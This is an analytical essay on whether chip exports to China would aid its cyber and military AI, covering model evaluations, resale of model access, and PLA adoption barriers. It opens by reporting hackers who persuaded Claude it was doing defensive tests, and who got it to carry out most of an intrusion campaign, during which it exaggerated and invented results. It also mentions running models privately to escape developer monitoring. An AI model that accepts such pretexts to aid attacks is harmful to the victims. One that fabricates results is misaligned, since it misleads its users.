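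*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the operation worked. The hackers persuaded Claude that it was doing defensive security tests. Claude then carried out an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, from finding weak points to sorting stolen data, while people stepped in for a few decisions. Only a small number of the attempted break-ins succeeded. Claude also exaggerated its findings and invented some results, so the hackers had to check its work.

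In February 2026 Google reported a case with a clearer link to the ministry. APT31, a hacking group that US prosecutors have tied to the MSS's Hubei department, had used Google's Gemini model to analyse weaknesses and plan tests against American targets. OpenAI has found users who appeared to work on surveillance. In October 2025 it said it had banned accounts with apparent links to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked for help with a proposal for a system to compare the travel of Uyghurs and other "high-risk" people with police records.

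These users did not need AI chips in China because the models ran in American companies' data centres, so controls on chips did not stop them. American developers try to block users in China, but resellers get round the restrictions. TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* describes research by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who found proxy services openly reselling access to Claude on the shopping site Taobao and elsewhere.

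Washington can also restrict the models themselves, though this hurts its allies. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning.

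### What a lag of six months means

A Chinese service that wants to avoid American companies has to use a Chinese model, and the best open-weight models are six to seven months behind in cyber skills, by Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate. The difference is larger on the hardest tasks than this figure might suggest. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski report these results:

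| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Took full control of a target program, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | step 17 | step 28.5 |
| Completed the whole attack, in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less help from those models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

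A service with plenty of chips can make up for part of this gap by trying more often. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. At a 65% success rate, three attempts are enough. But repetition helps little with the tasks that Kimi K3 never completed, and every failed attempt may alert the defenders. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found in March 2026 that AI attacks tended to be fairly easy to detect.

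The lag also gives defenders time to use the better model first. Suppose that on the day of its release, the better model finds flaws in a company's software, and a Chinese model finds the same flaws when it catches up. The faster the company fixes the flaws, the fewer will remain by then. The table compares the present lag of about six and a half months with a lag of three and a half months.

| Time the company takes to fix half of its remaining flaws | Still open after 6.5 months | Still open after 3.5 months |
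|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1% | 9% |
| 3 months | 22% | 45% |
| 12 months | 69% | 82% |

H200 exports at the full US cap might shorten the lag by about three months, measured against all the computing power China can already use and assuming the slower of the two rates of progress used earlier. The lag therefore matters most to organisations that repair their systems fairly quickly. Those that take a year to fix half their flaws will be exposed either way, and Woodward and Rogoyski think AI may already be finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them. Defenders also lose the head start when they cannot use the best American models, as happened in June.

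### Running a strong model in private

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. The test was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards. If the lag of six to seven months holds, a Chinese security service could download a model with similar skills around the middle of 2027.

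If the service ran a model on its own machines, no American company would be monitoring its use. Anthropic could detect GTG-1002 because the hackers' instructions passed through its systems, and a developer can close an account when it finds abuse. With a private copy, the hackers could remove the safeguards and train the model further on their own methods and on stolen source code. Defenders would have to find the attack in their own networks, without a warning from the model's developer.

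Even a large campaign would need few chips by commercial standards. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per attempt in the British test was $168. That would buy about 112 chip-hours at the $1.50 per chip-hour that Northwestern Polytechnical University paid for H200s, so 1,000 chips could make more than 200 such attempts a day. By comparison, GTG-1002 attacked only about 30 organisations in all. This estimate is rough because OpenAI's prices cover more than the cost of chips and a Chinese model might need more computing power for the same work.

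China's own factories can supply a thousand chips many times over, so chip exports would help such a service mainly by improving the next model it downloads. The service would still have to choose targets, hide where the attacks came from and check whether the model's findings were real.

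## What limits military use of advanced AI

A hacking unit can use a better model soon after downloading it, because the model, the tools and the target are all software. A missile brigade also needs sensors that can find ships, radio links that survive jamming, and officers who will act on a model's advice. More American chips would help only with tasks limited by a lack of computing power.

### How much computing each task needs

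A drone that recognises tanks might run a small detector that needs 10 billion operations per picture. At 30 pictures a second, the detector would use less than a thousandth of an H200's peak speed. An H200 also draws up to 700 watts, far too much for a small drone, so designers use a cheap low-power chip instead. Training the detector takes little computing too. A single H200 could go through a million labelled pictures 100 times in about two hours. It is much harder to collect a million pictures of the right vehicles, in mud, smoke and camouflage, and label them correctly.

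Imagery analysis needs more computing power, though still not much. If satellites photographed the whole South China Sea once a day at half a metre per pixel, they would produce about 14 million 1,000-by-1,000-pixel images daily. About six H200s could run a 7-billion-parameter model on all of them. Clouds, gaps between satellite passes and slow links to the ground would limit analysts more than a shortage of chips.

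Planning, cyber operations and research gain the most from models near the frontier. Running such a model takes only tens or hundreds of chips, so chip exports would help these uses mainly by improving the next model released. A planning model also needs current information about both sides' forces.

Weapons designers simulate explosions, airflow and radar reflections, usually with 64-bit arithmetic. China's Sunway OceanLight supercomputer, built on Chinese processors, reportedly performs more than 10¹⁸ such operations a second. Matching it would take roughly 15,000 to 30,000 H200s, depending on the calculation. Nvidia's newer B300 has only a small fraction of the H200's 64-bit speed because it is designed for low-precision AI arithmetic. H200s could help an institute that has to wait for time on a national supercomputer. But designers of nuclear weapons also have to check their simulations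 against real explosions, and China conducted only about 45 nuclear tests before it stopped in 1996, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States.

| Task | Computing needed | Main constraint | Would more US chips remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising targets on a drone or missile | One small onboard chip | Labelled data, sensors, jamming | No |
| Sorting imagery, translating messages | A few to dozens of AI chips | Sensor coverage, data, links | Rarely |
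| Planning and command | Tens to hundreds | Current data, testing, trust | No, though better models would help |
| Cyber operations and research | Tens to hundreds to run a model, thousands to train it | Quality of the best available model | Partly, through civilian developers |
| Weapons design | Hundreds to tens of thousands | Test data and reliable simulation software | For some laboratories |

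### What Chinese military researchers write

*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, RAND, 2026) is the most recent broad review of Chinese military writing on AI. It covers more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025. Most of the research it covers is about the "kill chain", the series of steps from detecting a target to striking it.

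Two writers from an air defence brigade in the Eastern Theatre Command, which faces Taiwan, described one version in PLA Daily, the military's newspaper. Headquarters would publish a live list of targets instead of choosing in advance which unit strikes what. Software would estimate how much damage each available weapon could do and assign the strikes, much as a taxi app assigns drivers. Other researchers work on combining data from land, sea, air and space, coordinating groups of drones, and speeding up communications.

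Speeding up one step of an attack may do little to shorten the whole process. Suppose, with invented numbers, that identifying a ship takes 10 minutes, getting approval to fire takes 20 and the missile's flight takes 10. A model that identifies the ship in one minute cuts the total from 40 minutes to 31. A model ten times faster than that would save less than another minute, because approval and flight would still take 30 minutes.

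The PLA's own writers also describe a shortage of real-world data, algorithms that perform poorly with small samples, and commanders who know little about AI. They worry that an enemy could exploit the new systems.

Wang and colleagues searched PLA Daily, state television and 16 academic journals, some of which do not belong to the PLA. They added some of the journals during the search. They had only the abstracts of some articles, and they could not tell which articles had influenced the armed forces. Many papers on drone swarms would show that researchers are interested in swarms, but not that the PLA can use them.

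Bresnick's earlier review, *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), found many of the same worries in 59 Chinese papers from 2020 to 2022 on obstacles to military AI. PLA authors wrote 20 of them and defence-industry researchers 16. Most of the experts thought the United States was ahead. Their doubts about AI's ability to reason are now out of date, since they wrote before or just after ChatGPT appeared, but their complaints about data and communications probably still hold. Bresnick also counted recommendations as signs of weakness, because criticising the PLA openly can damage a career. This is sensible, but it may count a routine call for better sensors as an admission that the present ones are poor.

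The two reviews found different levels of concern about escalation. Most of the writers Bresnick reviewed feared that military AI could make wars more likely or harder to contain, while the RAND team found little discussion of this. The difference may come partly from how the reviews chose their articles. Bresnick searched for terms such as "deterrence", "nuclear weapons" and "strategic stability", and the RAND team mostly read engineering journals.

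### Data that chips cannot supply

China has not fought a war in over four decades, so it has almost no combat data of its own. Its exercises produce some data, but several experts in Bresnick's review thought the exercises were too small and mild to resemble a real battle. Researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that the military still kept some data on paper and seldom digitised it. Even data from a real war would be hard to label, because enemies try to make decoys look like launchers.

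Chips can partly make up for a shortage of real military data. With enough computing power, a laboratory can simulate millions of air battles and train a model on the results. But if the programmers have the wrong radar signature for an American aircraft, the simulations will repeat the error and the model will learn it. Distilling American models, as Chinese military researchers already do, helps with language and general reasoning, but it can't replace recordings of American submarines.

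A few of the experts in Bresnick's review named computing power as a weakness in systems that combine data from many sensors. More chips could speed up the processing once the data arrived, but many of the complaints were about getting the data to those systems.

### Networks, testing and purchasing

High-definition video from one drone takes roughly five megabits a second, so 200 drones would need about a gigabit a second, more than many military radio links can carry. Experts in Bresnick's review complained that parts of the PLA rely on old and fragile data links, and that information often stays on the machine that collected it. Drones can analyse their own video and send back only the results, but they do the analysis on small onboard chips. Sending data from underwater vehicles is even harder, because radio signals travel very poorly through seawater.

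Keeping a model on a closed network makes it harder to hack, but also harder to update with new data and software. PLA writers worry that an enemy could plant a backdoor in an AI system or feed it fake signals, according to Wang and colleagues. Two professors at the PLA's Army Engineering University also warned of attacks on computing centres and power plants. A command that depends on a large cluster of chips would have another site to defend.

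Testing takes time no matter how many chips the PLA has. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. They can run many of these in simulation, but they also need some with real missiles, aircraft and jamming. Each new version of the model may behave differently, so they have to repeat at least some of the tests, and more frequent releases require more testing. The experts in Bresnick's review wrote that China lacked common standards for such tests. They also wanted engineers to test drones both alone and in swarms, because a part that works by itself may fail when others depend on it.

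Purchasing can also slow adoption. Some of the experts say the PLA keeps poor track of its data and does not make it visible to suppliers. A company bidding for a targeting contract may therefore not know what data exists to train its model.

### Commanders who have to trust the machine

The PLA has long criticised its officers as unable to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make operational decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises, failings it calls the "five incapables". AI advice could help such officers, but those who cannot judge a situation will also struggle to notice when the advice is wrong.

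In June 2026, PLA Daily called AI sycophancy, the tendency of models to alter facts to suit a user's biases, a "severe threat" (Liu (2026), in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*). Sycophancy could be particularly harmful in a force whose junior officers are reluctant to contradict their commanders, because the model would further reinforce what a commander already believes.

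The PLA is trying to train its people to make better use of AI. In June 2025 it announced a university for the Information Support Force, whose ten majors include big data and data links. Researchers have also proposed standard courses and temporary postings to civilian projects where officers would work with AI. These measures will take years to reach senior commanders.

Xi has removed many of those commanders. The party expelled nine senior officers in October 2025, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, another vice-chairman, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. That left only Xi and one other member of the seven appointed to the commission in 2022. The purge has also reached purchasing. In 2023 the department that buys the PLA's weapons asked the public for tips about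 corrupt contracts going back to 2017.

No public study measures what the purge has done to military AI. Officers who fear investigators may avoid unfamiliar suppliers and leave difficult decisions to their superiors. Bresnick, in *China Bets Big on Military AI*, also suggests that the PLA's centralised decision-making could limit what it gains from AI advisers. But a leader who distrusts his generals may find AI advice more attractive. PLA Daily has long held that AI cannot replace commanders, and Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, argues that Xi is testing this principle.

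### Why owning a technology is not enough

Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory says that a military innovation spreads more slowly the more it costs and the more an organisation has to change to use it. Change is hardest when it threatens a force's idea of its main job or the status of its leading officers. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz uses the theory to explain cases like the aircraft carrier. Britain's navy invented the carrier in 1918 but at first used its planes mainly to spot targets for battleships. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, turned it into a mobile airfield.

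An open-weight model costs the PLA almost nothing to obtain, so the theory implies that simple uses will spread quickly. Software that sorts satellite pictures saves analysts time without threatening any general's authority. A system that assigns targets across several services is much harder to adopt, because it takes decisions away from the people who now make them. Horowitz also observes that autocracies have a reason to hand decisions to algorithms, because they distrust their own people. Xi could therefore be keener on such a system than the officers who would have to use it are.

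Jeffrey Ding, whose work on industrial revolutions stresses the spread of technology over its invention, and Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind expect a longer process. Their paper *Engines of power* (2023) compares AI to electricity. Armies took decades to benefit fully from electricity because it improved many separate things, from lighting and radio to factories. Countries with a broad civilian electrical industry gained the most. In 1914 Russia had 18 modern submarines and used them well, but it had few electrical engineers and relied on foreign suppliers. At the Battle of Tannenberg that year, one of its two armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans learned the Russians' marching orders from poorly protected messages and captured 100,000 men.

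If AI follows the same timetable as electricity, its full military effects may not arrive until around the 2050s. But software spreads much faster than wires and motors, and Ding and Dafoe cite evidence that new technologies now take less time to raise productivity. They also draw mainly on one historical case.

Ding and Dafoe's point about the civilian base is more useful for judging chip exports. China has a very large AI industry, which should help the PLA if the two work closely together. They described the links between China's military and civilian information technology as weak, but contracts that private companies won in 2023 and 2024 suggest those links have improved. On this theory, chips sold to civilian companies would also help the PLA slowly, by increasing the number of engineers and suppliers it can hire. Ding has argued that the United States is better than China at spreading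 key technologies (The Wire China).

### Nine years of Maven

The Pentagon had access to the world's best chips and still needed years to make AI a normal part of military work. Its Project Maven began in 2017 as a way to analyse drone video. Its first algorithms reached American forces in the Middle East within about eight months. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the software company Palantir took over as the main supplier, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

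Maven later grew into a platform that combines data from many sensors and helps with targeting (*Pentagon Expands Use of Palantir AI in New Defense Contract* (2026)). By March 2026 every US regional command used it (Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026)). But the US Army had only held its first week of classes for instructors that February, and was still developing a standard eight-hour course (U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*). A memo of 9 March gave the Pentagon until the end of September to make Maven a programme of record, meaning a permanent programme with its own budget (DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026)).

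Horowitz had listed Maven among the easier cases because analysing drone video threatened nobody's status. A small group still had to push it through against Pentagon inertia, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson discussed in Annahar's *The rise of algorithmic war*. If the PLA took as long as the Pentagon did with Maven to spread the systems it began building around DeepSeek in 2025, it would finish in about 2034. That is close to 2035, the date Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities gave for the capabilities that chip controls mainly affect.

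The PLA could move faster than the United States did with Maven, because Maven's builders spent their first years with much weaker models than those available now, and the PLA can study what they did. But it lacks the combat experience that American forces used to improve the system.

### Why the PLA might adopt AI faster

General-purpose models weaken two of the obstacles that PLA writers complain about, the lack of data and the lack of skilled staff. Such a model has already learned to read and translate text and write code, so a unit may need only a few hundred examples to adapt it to a new job. Officers can give it instructions in ordinary Chinese. It can also write software that converts one service's data into another's format, work that would otherwise require scarce engineers.

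Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* judges that the PLA and China's defence industry have very likely adapted language models for intelligence work, such as analysing reports and answering questions. The small, short projects that Probasco and colleagues found let the PLA drop failures before spending much on them. Poor staff may be a reason to adopt AI as well as an obstacle, if the PLA wants AI advisers to make up for weak officers.

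This argument is strongest for work with text and code. A model trained on most of the internet can draw on a great deal of information about writing a logistics report, but very little about how a particular American submarine sounds in the Philippine Sea. A prototype that works well in a demonstration may also fail when hundreds of units try to connect it to their own networks.

If general-purpose models do remove these obstacles, any delay in China's civilian models would soon affect the PLA too. People who think the PLA can adopt AI quickly therefore have more reason to worry about chip exports than people who think it will struggle.

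### Systems already in use

The PLA's best-documented use of AI is in logistics. PLA news reports describe army, navy and air force units in several regions using AI to manage warehouses, with the goal of automating them fully. Wang and colleagues found no comparable evidence that AI had sped up strikes or that groups of machines were working together in operational units, only conceptual discussions of these uses. Secrecy could explain some of the difference, since armed forces have less reason to hide warehouse systems than targeting systems.

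Official Chinese footage shows the GJ-11 drone flying with a crewed J-20 fighter, and China paraded several unmanned weapons in September 2025. In January 2026 state television reported that researchers at the National University of Defense Technology had tested software that lets one person control more than 200 drones. The drones reportedly flew in formation and divided up reconnaissance tasks, but a test flight doesn't show how well they would work if they were jammed or some were lost.

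Evidence of command systems is weaker. The South China Morning Post has run the headline "China deploys new battlefield AI in command tent" and said the AI "outsmarts everyone", but that is a boast, not a test result. According to IANS, the House committees that listed military requests for DeepSeek did not identify any live operation in which the PLA had used it.

The PLA is still looking for ideas even in logistics. PLA Daily reported that on 4 December 2026 the PLA held the final of its first contest for algorithms that help units manage their equipment.
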